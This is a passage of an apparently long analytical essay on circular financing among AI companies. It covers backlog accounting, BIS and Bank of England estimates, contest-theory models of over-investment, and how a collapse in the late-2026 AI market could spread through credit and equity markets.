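The backlog, or remaining performance obligations, is firmer than the totals in press releases. It leaves out orders that the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, and it includes a contract only if the company judged at the outset that the customer would probably pay. The company must also disclose roughly when it expects to earn the money.

After that initial judgement, the company normally reports the full contract price, without discounting it for the chance that the customer will fail. It does not have to name the customers or say which ones it owns shares in. US companies must disclose when one customer brings in at least 10% of their revenue, but no equally specific rule covers the backlog, where a contract can remain for years before it produces any revenue. A supplier can therefore appear to have years of secure sales when most of them depend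 on one lab.

Oracle's $300 billion contract with OpenAI shows how large the problem can be. It starts in 2027 and could average $60 billion a year, according to Quartz. OpenAI's annualised revenue, which projects its recent sales over a full year, was about $50 billion in late November 2026, so its current sales would not cover that average payment even if it had no other costs. OpenAI has also promised $250 billion to Microsoft. *The NVIDIA <-> OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, an anonymous online compilation by pq-cybarg, lists another commitment of about $22.4 billion to CoreWeave. The three commitments add up to more than eleven years of OpenAI's revenue at its current rate.

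Quartz goes further and calls the Oracle deal "already underwater", because Oracle's shares have lost more market value than the contract's $300 billion. The comparison shows little, because the contract figure is revenue before Oracle's costs, while the fall in the shares reflects everything investors came to think about Oracle, including how much it had borrowed.

### Are the sales real?

People who say circular deals inflate demand may mean that the sales are shams, that the customers could not buy so much without their suppliers' money, or that investors are treating one forecast as several independent signs of demand. The last two claims can be true of a company even if its sales are real.

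*The Two AI Stories* (2025), a blog post from the CFA Institute, a professional body for financial analysts, refers to "round-tripped" revenue. In accounting scandals, round-tripping usually means that two companies pass money back and forth to create sales with no real business behind them. In the deals the post describes, however, the labs receive chips and cloud capacity, and the post acknowledges that businesses and consumers pay for the services the labs run on them.

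The public evidence strongly suggests that the sales are real. OpenAI's customers paid it $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and it needs an enormous number of chips to serve them. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* also describes shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. A company would have little reason to seek several gigawatts of power if its orders were fake.

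### Could the labs pay without their suppliers?

It is harder to tell whether purchases depend on suppliers' money, because that requires guessing what the labs would have bought without it. Nvidia's accounts allow a rough test. Its revenue was $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year (Wang and Chen, 2026, *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*) and $96 billion in the second. Over the same half-year, it added a net $31 billion to its stakes in private companies. If all that money had come straight back as orders, it would have paid for about 17% of Nvidia's sales in that period.

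The true share was probably lower. Labs also spend on staff and electricity, and some companies Nvidia invests in are not customers. Nolan cites a CNBC tally in *The Customer-Investor Loop Is the Real Moat* in which Nvidia's equity commitments for 2026 passed $40 billion, including up to $3.2 billion for Corning, which makes glass and optical fibre. On these figures, Nvidia's stakes cannot explain most of its sales, though 17% would still be a lot to lose.

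But Nvidia's stakes in its customers are only part of the help it gives them. A lender may offer better terms to a company that Nvidia has backed. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Global Securities, compared this to having parents co-sign a mortgage. Fortune (2025) reported that start-ups building data centres have had to pay interest of up to 15%, compared with 6% to 9% for a large established company. On a loan of $10 billion, the difference between 15% and 9% is $600 million a year. Nvidia's backing may not close the whole gap, but some projects that would lose money at 15% will go ahead at a lower rate. Nvidia then records the sale of chips for those projects, even if it has put in very little cash.

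Anthropic offers the best evidence for the defence. On 26 October 2026 it opened its accounts to outsiders by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company submits before selling shares to the public. It had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Its customers were apparently paying enough to cover its current costs, including computing power. Amazon's money may have been decisive in 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic was far smaller, but by 2026 Anthropic could have kept buying computing power without it, at least at that year's level.

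Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so its cash would cover about a sixth of them. The rest has to come from future customers, new investors or lenders. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic cannot easily get out of its commitments to suppliers if those customers leave, which they can do at any time.

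OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its third-quarter revenue was up by nearly half on the previous quarter, but its adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. *OpenAI's quarterly revenue soars to $10 billion, but its losses are still growing* (2026, title translated), an article on the Chinese financial site Jinrongjie, gives further details from the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, compared with about $1.50 in the second quarter. The adjusted figure leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, which would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. Some of the costs in that loss, such as the share pay, use no cash, but OpenAI plainly still needs outside money to continue buying computing power on this scale.

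That money does not all have to come from suppliers. Nvidia's $30 billion share purchase would cover less than three quarters of losses at the latest rate, and OpenAI was raising funds in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, The Straits Times reported. If other investors are willing to pay that price, OpenAI could probably replace Nvidia's money. But some may be willing partly because Nvidia has invested, and nobody can measure how many would stay away if it had not.

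Growth could solve OpenAI's problem. *OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time* (2026), another Jinrongjie article, relays a Bloomberg report that revenue was about 2.6 times as high as a year earlier. Another year at that pace would raise annualised revenue from $50 billion to $130 billion, and the Oracle contract would look much more manageable. However, annualised revenue was already about $50 billion at the end of September, so it had barely changed in two months.

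The same figure had caused confusion in October because it was $20 billion lower than what OpenAI had told investors a month before. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, writes that people took the gap as an admission of weakness. Much of the gap comes from accounting, because the higher number reportedly counted sales through partners in full, whereas OpenAI normally counts only its own share of some of them. Anthropic counts its cloud partners' sales in full, so its third-quarter revenue of about $17 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion. Anyone using either figure to judge final demand needs to know which method it follows.

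Defenders of the deals also argue that computing power is scarce. If OpenAI had not bought Nvidia's chips, another company would have, so Nvidia's investment affected who got the chips more than how many it sold. This is a good argument about past sales, and it probably explains why Nvidia's results would have been strong without its stakes. It is weaker for future sales, because some of the other buyers waiting for chips also have supplier backing, and the BIS warns that shortages encourage companies to lock in more capacity than they may need. Once supply catches up, it will matter much more whether customers can pay without their suppliers' help.

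Defenders also argue that suppliers' stakes are usually much smaller than the purchases, as with Microsoft and OpenAI. But the smaller the stake, the more the buyer needs money from its own customers, investors and lenders who have not yet promised any.

The CFA Institute post sensibly treats circular financing as a concern when demand funded by suppliers or investors outpaces what end users will sustain. By that standard, Anthropic's financing was not a concern in the first half of 2026 but OpenAI's was, although OpenAI's investors include many companies that sell it nothing. The argument that demand depends on money from suppliers and investors is therefore partly right, and it is strongest for OpenAI and for neoclouds that could not borrow cheaply on their own.

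### One forecast, several signs

Suppose a lab expects its customers to pay it $20 billion in 2029, so it agrees to rent $15 billion of computing power for that year. The cloud company adds $15 billion to its backlog and orders $9 billion of chips. The chip maker raises its sales forecast. A developer shows the lease to a bank and borrows $5 billion to build the data center.

An investor looking at the industry now sees a growing backlog, strong chip orders, a confident forecast and a bank willing to lend. All four depend on the lab's guess about 2029, so they are not separate reasons to believe in demand for AI. If the lab's customers pay only $10 billion, the cloud company, the chip maker, the developer and the bank may all be in trouble at once.

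Nobody in this example has broken an accounting rule. Each company reports its own contracts, and the rules do not require it to subtract orders that depend on the same final customer. Ordinary supply chains work the same way. A farmer, a miller and a baker all depend on how much bread people buy, and adding up their sales counts the same wheat three times. But people already buy bread, whereas much of the revenue that would pay for OpenAI's computing power does not exist yet.

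An unusually large number of other companies' plans depend on OpenAI's forecast. In November 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion, according to pq-cybarg, when its annualised revenue was about $20 billion. The commitments were spread across Microsoft, Oracle, AMD, Broadcom, CoreWeave and Nvidia. Some were conditional, so the total overstated what OpenAI was bound to pay. But each supplier could still use OpenAI's plans to justify building more, and lenders could use the suppliers' contracts to justify lending. The CFA Institute post notes that such long-term contracts encourage banks and private lenders to lend more.

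Wang and Chen recommend judging each layer of the AI industry separately. They find strong support for the big chip makers, which have large revenues and high margins, and more signs of a bubble among private labs with very high valuations. This approach usefully corrects claims that the whole industry is a mania. Its weakness is that chip makers' revenue comes from their customers' spending. If the labs are overvalued and their investors pull back, the chip makers will lose some of that revenue.

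Hyperscalers reduce the problem because they use AI in their own products and rent computing power to many other customers, so only part of the demand for chips depends on the forecasts of two or three labs. Still, the best-supported version of the complaint is that one forecast is counted several times. This can happen without fraud or a supplier owning a stake in its customer, so an ordinary supply contract like Oracle's can mislead investors as badly as a circular one.

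### How much the BIS counts as circular

The BIS gives its own measure in a bar chart titled "Circular AI financing is widespread". The three bars show AI labs' committed spending, hyperscalers' revenue and chip makers' revenue. The BIS divides each bar into circular and arm's length financing, using announced multi-year commitments as of April 2026.

The bars carry no printed values. The scale runs from zero to $800 billion, so no group's total exceeds that amount, but the BIS gives no figure for the circular share in the chapter. It writes only of a "sizeable share", which covers the data-centre leases as well as the circular deals. Adding the three bars would not give a total for the industry, because some money would be counted more than once. A lab's promise to spend $10 billion at a cloud company would appear once as the lab's spending and again as the cloud company's revenue, and the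 cloud company's chip order might appear a third time.

A more serious difficulty is deciding how much of a contract is circular. OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft and Oracle and Anthropic's deal with Microsoft and Nvidia together involve purchases of about $580 billion. If a whole contract counts as circular whenever the supplier owns a stake in the customer, the circular part is $280 billion, or 48%. If only the money suppliers invested counts, it is about $28 billion, or 5%.

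The BIS does not specify its method in the notes to the chart, but it describes circular financing there as a "reciprocal investment structure", which suggests that it counted whole contracts. Counting whole contracts is a reasonable way to measure how much of a supplier's expected revenue comes from companies it partly owns, and so how much it could lose in revenue and investments at the same time. It would be a very poor way to measure how much of that revenue is funded by the supplier's own money. A reader who takes the chart as evidence of fake demand could overstate the amount by a factor of ten.

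The tally also mixes different kinds of commitment, because it draws on announcements and press estimates as well as filings. Announcements tend to give the largest possible number, as they did for AMD's and Nvidia's deals with OpenAI. The BIS does not list the deals it included.

Read strictly, the narrower definition in the chart's notes would instead lower the total by leaving out Nvidia's shares in OpenAI and CoreWeave, though the notes may just be badly worded. The total also leaves out Nvidia's Ohio guarantee, which came later. *The AI investment race* (2026), by BIS economists, also uses disclosed deals to calibrate its model of over-investment, so any similar errors in that data would affect its results.

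Other tallies are no more precise. The CFA Institute post cites analysts' estimates of roughly $1 trillion in related commitments across suppliers, cloud platforms and developers, without separating firm contracts from proposals. The contracts are good evidence for the BIS's broad claim that circular deals are common and involve a lot of money, but the BIS chart cannot support a precise percentage.

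### What the $4 trillion measures

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report*, published on 26 November 2026, gave a much larger figure of just over $4 trillion for the hyperscalers' total potential exposure. It also described AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", but the $4 trillion is not an estimate of the circular part.

The Bank of England's estimate covers what the hyperscalers owe or might have to pay, including their existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) lists the companies as Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX. SpaceX now owns xAI but is not one of the BIS's five hyperscalers.

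Much of that money has nothing to do with circular deals. If Alphabet sells bonds to a pension fund and builds a data centre for its own search engine, the debt counts towards the $4 trillion, although the financing is at arm's length. The figure is also not an estimate of losses, as Faisal notes. The hyperscalers will receive buildings, chips and electricity for much of what they pay, and they may never have to pay out on some of the guarantees.

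The figure is useful because it includes commitments that are easy to miss on a balance sheet. The BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* describes a typical arrangement in which a separate company borrows to build a data centre, and a hyperscaler owns a minority stake in the company and signs a long lease on the data centre. Most of the debt stays off the hyperscaler's balance sheet, but its rent pays the interest. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing". According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England warned that such arrangements make it harder to judge whether companies can meet their future obligations.

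The BIS chart counts revenue that customers have promised the hyperscalers, while the Bank's $4 trillion figure counts payments the hyperscalers have committed to make. OpenAI's promise to buy $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft therefore belongs in the BIS tally, and any lease Microsoft signs to provide those services belongs in the Bank's figure. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose the revenue but still owe the rent, unless the lease let it leave.

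## The theory: the BIS model of an AI investment race

*The AI investment race*, by BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, uses a model of competition to explain why well-run companies would build more than demand for AI justifies. The BIS included a graph from an early version of the model in its June report and published the full paper as Working Paper 1367 on 14 July 2026. The paper gives its author's views, which are not necessarily those of the BIS or its member central banks.

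Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, and around three times that level where demand is less elastic, meaning lower prices bring in few extra sales. Rungcharoenkitkul attributes the excess to competition, and later cites circular financing and debt as reasons the boom may end badly.

The general manager of the BIS, Hernández de Cos, made a similar point at the launch of the June report, warning that the fight for market share may already have caused over-investment, according to Jinrongjie's *The BIS warns that the AI investment boom may create systemic risk* (2026, title translated).

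### Racing for a fixed prize

The paper builds on contest theory, the study of competitions in which everyone pays to take part and nobody gets the money back. A textbook contest, much simpler than Rungcharoenkitkul's model, shows the basic problem. Several firms compete for a prize worth V, and each firm's share of the prize equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x and its rivals together spend R, then

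profit = V × x / (x + R) − x

Each firm keeps raising its spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one more dollar of the prize. With n identical firms, that happens when each spends

x = (n − 1)V / n²

Five firms competing for a $1 trillion prize would spend $160 billion each, or $800 billion in all. Each would get a fifth of the prize, $200 billion, and keep $40 billion as profit. These numbers illustrate the logic and are not estimates for AI.

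If the five firms agreed to spend $16 billion each instead, they would still divide the prize equally, and each would earn a profit of $184 billion. But the agreement would be very hard to keep. A firm that secretly raised its spending to $189 billion would take about three quarters of the prize and make a profit of roughly $558 billion. Its rivals would have to respond, and spending would climb back towards $160 billion each. At that level, no firm could gain by spending less on its own. If one firm halved its spending to $80 billion, its profit would fall from $40 billion to $31 billion.

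In the BIS model, a firm that invests more takes most of its gain from its rivals, and it has no reason to count their losses. Total investment is therefore far too high, even though each firm is behaving sensibly.

Goswami calls this a strategic trap and treats it separately from circular financing, which seems right. Goswami also describes heavy investment as the dominant choice for any large firm, which in game theory means the best choice whatever the others do. This description is slightly too strong for the textbook contest, because a firm would do best to stay out if its rivals were already spending $1 trillion between them.

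Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that a few winners take most of the market's revenue, which makes the race fiercer. In the textbook version, this means that a lead in spending brings a more than proportional lead in market share. If a firm that spends 10% more than a rival gets a share about 13% larger than the rival's, the five firms spend $200 billion each, together equal to the whole prize.

Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) suggests that a low-cost competitor such as DeepSeek could reduce the reward for being ahead, but could also make the others race harder to avoid dropping out. In the textbook contest, a sixth firm raises total spending from $800 billion to $833 billion if the prize stays the same. If that firm's low prices also halve the prize, total spending falls to $417 billion. The smaller prize affects spending much more than the extra competitor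 does, at least for money not yet spent. Firms that have already built for a $1 trillion prize would take a loss.

### When the spending is useful

In the textbook contest, spending only affects who gets a fixed prize. AI investment also makes the prize bigger, because more computing power lets companies serve more customers. The efficient level of investment is therefore well above zero, and the question is how far the race pushes investment beyond that level.

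A small change to the example shows how this works. Suppose the industry's revenue grows with the square root of its investment, so that four times the investment brings in twice the revenue, and suppose that investing $1 trillion brings in $2 trillion. That happens to be the level at which the five firms together make the most money. But if each again gets a share of revenue equal to its share of investment, they will invest $3.24 trillion and bring in $3.6 trillion. (For revenue of k√X, the best joint choice is √X = k/2, while n racing firms go on to √X = k(1 − 1/2n). With five firms, that makes the race 0.9²/0.5², or 3.24, times as large.)

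The firms still make a profit if everything goes to plan, but they have much less room for disappointment:

| Revenue turns out to be | Surplus if they invest $1 trillion | Surplus if they race and invest $3.24 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Half what they expected | Zero | $1.44 trillion loss |
| What they expected | $1 trillion | $0.36 trillion |
| Twice what they expected | $3 trillion | $3.96 trillion |

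*The AI investment race* uses a far richer model, which Rungcharoenkitkul fitted to company accounts and disclosed deals. Investment is 1.5 times the efficient level in what the paper describes as a conservative baseline, so about $333 billion of every trillion dollars invested is excess. At three times the efficient level, the excess is about $667 billion.

The difference between those two results is very large and depends on how customers respond to lower prices. If the industry doubles its capacity and has to cut prices by 20% to sell it all, revenue rises by 60%, so much of the new capacity serves new demand. If it has to cut prices by 45% instead, revenue rises by only 10%, and a company that expands is mostly taking business from its rivals. Nobody knows how much AI people will buy at prices well below today's, so the direction of the estimate is more convincing than its size.

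### From overbuilding to a bust

An industry can overbuild without collapsing, but Rungcharoenkitkul adds several features to the model that make a collapse more likely or more damaging. The first is the rush to commit early.

Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will earn $18 billion if demand is strong or $4 billion if it is weak, with equal chances. Building now has an expected profit of $1 billion. A company with no rivals would do better to wait a year and build only if demand is strong, for an expected profit of $4 billion. But if rivals are building now, a latecomer might earn only $11 billion even in a strong market, which reduces the expected profit from waiting to $0.5 billion. The company therefore builds now and accepts a 50% chance of losing $6 billion. If several companies reason this way and demand turns out to be weak, they all find out after they have built.

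Debt reduces a data centre owner's ability to wait for better times, even though it does not make the data centre any less useful. Suppose a company owns data centres worth $10 billion, and its lenders require that its debt not exceed 80% of their value. If their value falls to $8 billion, a company that owes $4 billion is still within the limit. One that owes $7 billion has to sell $3 billion of its data centres to repay its lenders, which is more than the $2 billion fall in value.

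Debt may also encourage the race. James Brander and Tracy Lewis argued in a 1986 article, which Rungcharoenkitkul cites, that companies with a lot of debt compete more aggressively. Their shareholders keep the gains if a gamble succeeds, while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails.

Forced sales are more worrying because AI hardware is specialised. The obvious buyers are other AI companies, which would be in trouble at the same time. Each sale then lowers the price for everyone, which pushes more indebted companies past their limits. Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny set out this argument about specialised assets in 1992. In *The AI investment race*, the losses from such sales grow with debt.

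Chips make the problem worse because they age quickly. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, contrast them with the long-lived assets that new companies could buy cheaply after the telecom bust of 2001. An owner who stores AI chips until demand recovers may find that nobody wants them by then. The buildings and power connections should keep their value better, so a lender with a claim on those is safer than one with a claim on the chips.

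Circular stakes are the other source of fragility. In the model, hyperscalers take shares in AI labs, and the labs promise in return to buy computing power from them. This lets a lab commit to more computing power than it could otherwise afford, but leaves the hyperscaler exposed to the lab as both an investor and a supplier. The model does not cover some real deals, such as a chip maker's shares in a lab or a guarantee like Nvidia's in Ohio.

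### Reading the BIS graph

The graph in the June report shows how the race could turn out for the whole industry. The BIS plots cumulative AI capital expenditure for 2025 to 2030, from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion, against the industry's "net economic surplus" (revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service). Markers show spending to date and the $3 trillion to $4 trillion that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, projected by 2030.

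In the "AI delivers" scenario, the industry earns all the revenue the model predicts. In the "AI disappoints" scenario, productivity falls by 50%, some partnerships between hyperscalers and labs break up, and indebted companies sell assets cheaply. The surplus shrinks as companies invest more, and in the bad scenario it can become a loss. The BIS does not give a probability for either scenario, so the graph is a stress test rather than a forecast.

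Current plans may exceed what the graph allows for. *Speculative-Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) cites an estimate by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that announced and planned American data centres could involve about $8.2 trillion of spending between 2026 and 2032. At an even pace, that spending would pass $4.5 trillion before the end of 2029. The estimate includes power infrastructure, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, and many of the plans may never be carried out.

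The graph's bad scenario combines a fall in productivity with the breakup of partnerships and forced sales, so the gap between the two curves cannot show how much damage the circular partnerships do. A third curve, with the same fall in productivity but no circular stakes, would have made the graph much more useful.

The measure also counts only what companies earn. If overbuilding made AI very cheap, its users could gain a great deal while the companies that built the data centres lost money. Shareholders and lenders, who matter most for financial stability, would still bear the loss shown on the graph, but the loss to society could be smaller.

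### How one failure spreads

Rungcharoenkitkul also analyses the industry as a network of companies linked by financial exposures. One firm's failure can spread to others through these links, and the danger is greater when the network is more concentrated.

More links can make the system safer as well as more dangerous. For example, if a lab fails owing $12 billion to one supplier that can absorb a loss of only $10 billion, the supplier fails too. If the lab instead owes $3 billion to each of four such suppliers, all four survive.

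Now suppose the lab owes $60 billion. If it owes everything to one supplier, that supplier fails, but the other three survive as long as they have no claims on the failed one. If the lab owes each supplier $15 billion, all four fail. Daron Acemoglu, Asuman Ozdaglar and Alireza Tahbaz-Salehi proved a general version of this result in a 2015 article, which *The AI investment race* also cites. Dense links in a financial network share out losses, which helps firms absorb small shocks but spreads the damage from large ones.

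An AI bust would probably be a large shock, since so many companies have made plans that depend on the same forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that the network is concentrated. Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Circular relationships among AI firms*, studied 1,246 AI companies and found 972 investment relationships among them between 2021 and 2025. They called a relationship circular if one company invested in another and the two also traded with each other at any point in those years. Circular deals made up only 16.1% of the deals between AI companies but 46.4% of their total value. The average circular deal was therefore about four and a half times as large as the average non-circular deal.

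This definition is much looser than the June report's, because it does not require a purchase commitment or any connection between the investment and the trade. In 64% of cases, the investor supplied the company it invested in, while the rest included customers that funded their suppliers. Frost and colleagues also counted the full value of a funding round if any of its AI investors traded with the recipient, so 46.4% overstates how much money came from trading partners. The figures are better evidence that large deals and trading links occur together than of how much money is circulating.

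The AI network also differs from the bank networks that much of this theory describes. If a bank cannot repay another bank, the second bank may be unable to repay a third. But if Microsoft's shares in OpenAI became worthless, Microsoft would be poorer without having missed a payment to anyone. Hyperscalers and Nvidia also have large profits to absorb losses. A chain of defaults would be more likely to run through neoclouds, developers and their lenders, which have borrowed heavily relative to their assets. For the strongest companies, the damage would come mainly through cancelled orders and smaller budgets, which can badly hurt an economy even if no company goes bankrupt.

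### What circular stakes add

The main result of *The AI investment race*, that companies invest too much, does not depend on circular financing. In the examples above, all five firms could be spending their own money. A bust can also happen without circular financing. When revenue halves in the square-root example, the industry loses $1.44 trillion even though no firm has borrowed or owns shares in another. Forced sales require debt, but the debt can be an ordinary bank loan. A cascade requires a financial link between companies, such as a lease or an unpaid bill.

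Rungcharoenkitkul finds that the race to commit early "through debt and circular financing" makes a bust more likely. This result bears most directly on the BIS's warning, but it covers debt and circular financing together. A ban on circular deals might do little good if labs replaced them with loans, since labs have to repay loans but not money raised by selling shares.

Circular stakes could still increase total spending in the race by funding companies that could not otherwise raise enough money to enter. In the textbook contest, total spending rises from $667 billion with three firms to $800 billion with five. A stake also concentrates losses and can attract other investors' money, as in the deals described earlier.

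A supplier might also be the right investor. Frost and colleagues point out that a supplier can often see better than an outside lender how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the customer's business is growing. A cloud company that knows a lab's machines are busy all night may sensibly fund the lab when a bank would refuse. Some customers also need to secure scarce inputs. CITP Blog's *Lifespan of AI Chips* describes hyperscalers and their partner labs as integrated coalitions, in which control of infrastructure helps the whole group compete. On this view, the stakes work like a partial merger, and a merged company would also carry the risks of both businesses.

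A supplier's knowledge is much more useful for telling a good lab from a bad one than for judging whether the whole industry is building too much, because every lab's machines can be busy during a boom.

Shared ownership could even calm the race. Microsoft owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it loses something when either takes business from the other. But Microsoft also sells computing power to both labs, so it seems unlikely to discourage them from buying more.

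All this fits the BIS's description of circular financing as an amplifier. In the theory, competition is the main cause of over-investment, and debt matters at least as much as circular stakes for what happens afterwards.

### If AI pays off more than expected

AI might be worth more than the model assumes. In the square-root example, if revenue is twice what the firms expected, their $3.24 trillion of investment brings in $7.2 trillion. The best amount to invest would have been $4 trillion, so even in a race they would have built slightly too little.

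This only works if the payoff takes the firms by surprise. If they had known that revenue would double, they would have invested about $13 trillion, again 3.24 times the best level. Good news about AI makes companies' past investment worthwhile and encourages them to invest even more in the next round. Rungcharoenkitkul likewise finds that only a strong productivity gain can sustain the boom, and that larger booms end in deeper busts.

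Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, note that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice that in 2026. They argue that these companies risk bankruptcy unless they expect profits to grow to match. They then calculate how large a productivity boom would make the investment plans reasonable.

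Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*, a newsletter on AI economics, reports that the companies' investment, if rational, implies a productivity boom of about 170% in the AI sector. The effect on GDP by 2030 ranges from 5 percentage points, already a very large gain in a few years, to 58. The newsletter recommends the 5-point scenario as the most useful for decisions because the higher ones depend on speculative further booms.

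The race makes it risky to infer the payoff from the amount invested. Companies competing for market share can each act rationally while the industry spends more than the payoff justifies. An analyst who saw the $3.24 trillion in the example and assumed it was the best amount for the industry would overestimate the payoff by 80%. Windfall Trust says the estimates rest on strong assumptions about market power, the probability of a boom and the cost of adjusting to it.

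Investors have to be right about customers' incomes as well as the technology, because even very capable AI might not attract enough paying customers. The BIS report includes a separate model by Rungcharoenkitkul in which automation can shift so much income away from workers that demand for what AI produces begins to shrink. Growth first rises, then falls below its historical rate of 2% a year because companies no longer find it profitable to automate more tasks. In another scenario of the same model, AI improves itself and growth accelerates.

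### A boom that depends on confidence

Caballero, an economist at MIT, gives a quite different account of the boom in a paper drafted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026. In his model, high share prices can be both justified and fragile.

The argument depends on two effects of AI. First, AI keeps the return on new capital level while it spreads through the economy. Each extra ordinary machine usually earns less than the last, because there are only so many workers to use them, but AI can do some of the workers' tasks itself. Second, AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more of it. Those extra savings eventually push interest rates down, which makes high share prices easier to justify.

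The economy can settle where the return on capital equals the return that its owners require:

r(K) = [ρ / (1 + θW) + δ] × q

Here r(K) is what an extra unit of capital earns when the economy has K units, W is the owners' wealth, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. The parameter ρ measures the owners' impatience, and θ measures how much they value wealth for its own sake. The ratio q is the market value of capital divided by its replacement cost. As W rises, the owners accept a lower return.

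Because r(K) stays level for a while as the required return falls, the two sides can be equal at three amounts of capital. The middle one is unstable. At the lowest, the economy has little AI and high interest rates, and at the highest, it has a lot of AI and low rates.

If investors become confident that the economy will reach the high outcome, share prices rise and companies invest more. As companies install AI, capital owners become richer and save more, and interest rates eventually fall enough to justify the high prices. Rates can stay high early in the boom, so high rates today would not prove that investors are wrong. The transition also requires investment to respond to share prices neither too slowly nor too quickly.

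The same process can run backwards. If investors lose confidence partway through, share prices fall, companies stop investing, and the economy returns to the low outcome. This can happen without any change in the technology, because investors acting on their pessimism bring about the outcome they expected.

In *The AI investment race*, the main danger is that companies build too much and then earn less revenue than they expected. Caballero shows how a crash could come first and cause the disappointing revenue. A larger payoff from AI is also more reassuring in Caballero's model, because if AI is productive enough, the low outcome disappears and the economy can settle only at the high one.

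The two economists also reach different conclusions about the same shift of income towards the owners of capital. In Caballero's model, this shift provides the savings that support the boom, while in Rungcharoenkitkul's model of automation it can take away the customers that AI companies need. Neither model establishes which effect is stronger. That depends on how much of the demand for AI comes from workers' spending and how readily owners invest their savings.

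Caballero calls the paper a "possibility argument" and does not claim that actual share prices and investment fully fit the model. The model has no competing firms or circular stakes, which shows that a boom can be fragile without them. But it suggests that they could matter through AI companies' borrowing costs. Higher borrowing costs raise the return that investment has to earn, and a large enough rise removes the high outcome. Faster obsolescence of chips and larger government deficits do the same.

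Suppliers' guarantees keep those borrowing costs down. If Nvidia became reluctant to give new ones just as investors lost confidence, lenders would charge more, and data centres that looked profitable with Nvidia's support might never be built.

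## Credit and equity markets: how a collapse could spread

When the BIS published its warning in June, AI shares were expensive and most companies could borrow cheaply. By December, AI shares had fallen sharply and lenders had become wary of the most indebted AI companies. Part of the BIS's account of how a bust would spread can therefore be checked against what happened.

The BIS describes separately the steps by which a collapse could spread. Put in order, they start with an AI lab that cannot pay for the computing power it has promised to buy and end with households that spend less because their shares have fallen.

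| Link | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A lab cannot meet its commitments | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had failed, though OpenAI was reportedly behind its revenue targets |
| Its supplier loses sales and the value of its stake together | Share prices of labs and suppliers fell together, but Nvidia's sales kept growing |
| Hyperscalers cut spending | Conjecture: Nvidia still reported very strong demand in November |
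| Contractors and neoclouds cannot service their debts | CoreWeave's bonds fell to distressed prices, but banks were still preparing to lend to it |
| Lenders charge other companies more | A broad measure of credit risk rose, but spillovers were limited |
| Households spend less | Conjecture |

These steps can happen in a different order. Share prices and borrowing costs depend on what investors expect, so lenders can become alarmed about a neocloud while its customers are still paying. Something like this happened in the autumn.

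### The autumn fall in AI shares

Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% from their peak on 6 October to 20 November, wiping more than $2.5 trillion off the company's value (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Over the same period, the Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 17.9%, and the S&P 500, which covers large American companies across industries, fell 11.6%.

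On the last of those days, Nvidia fell 14% and Anthropic fell 8.5% in its first full day of trading. Nvidia both owns shares in Anthropic and sells to it, but only the fall in share prices resembled the double loss that makes circular financing dangerous. Anthropic closed at $88.91, still above the $83 at which it had sold its shares, and Nvidia had just raised its revenue outlook for 2027.

Circular financing was also only one of many possible causes. In early November, Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed a sharp fall in tech stocks partly to the American midterm elections, which made investors fear limits on data-centre construction. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The S&P 500 fell 4.4% in that sell-off, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off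 in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bomey also cites the scandal around Jensen Huang, possible export controls on chips, and an SEC investigation of Nvidia's accounting.

Li Ying (2026) of the Chinese news agency Cailian Press reports that Nvidia's board restored Huang as chief executive on 23 November, and that the shares rose by more than 30% in a day. A share price that moves this much on a change of chief executive is a poor measure of the risk in the contracts of Nvidia's customers.

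The best evidence for the first link came on 4 December, when Nvidia fell nearly 8% after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its internal revenue targets, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026). Semafor had also reported that Nvidia might delay a quarterly filing, which makes the cause harder to isolate. But Hindustan Times' *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off* (2026) describes other AI shares falling too, which a late filing at Nvidia would not obviously explain. The news about OpenAI therefore probably contributed to the fall, but it is not possible to say how much.

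### Who has borrowed

A fall in share prices can lead to missed payments only if somebody owes money, and the AI industry owes much more than it did two years ago.

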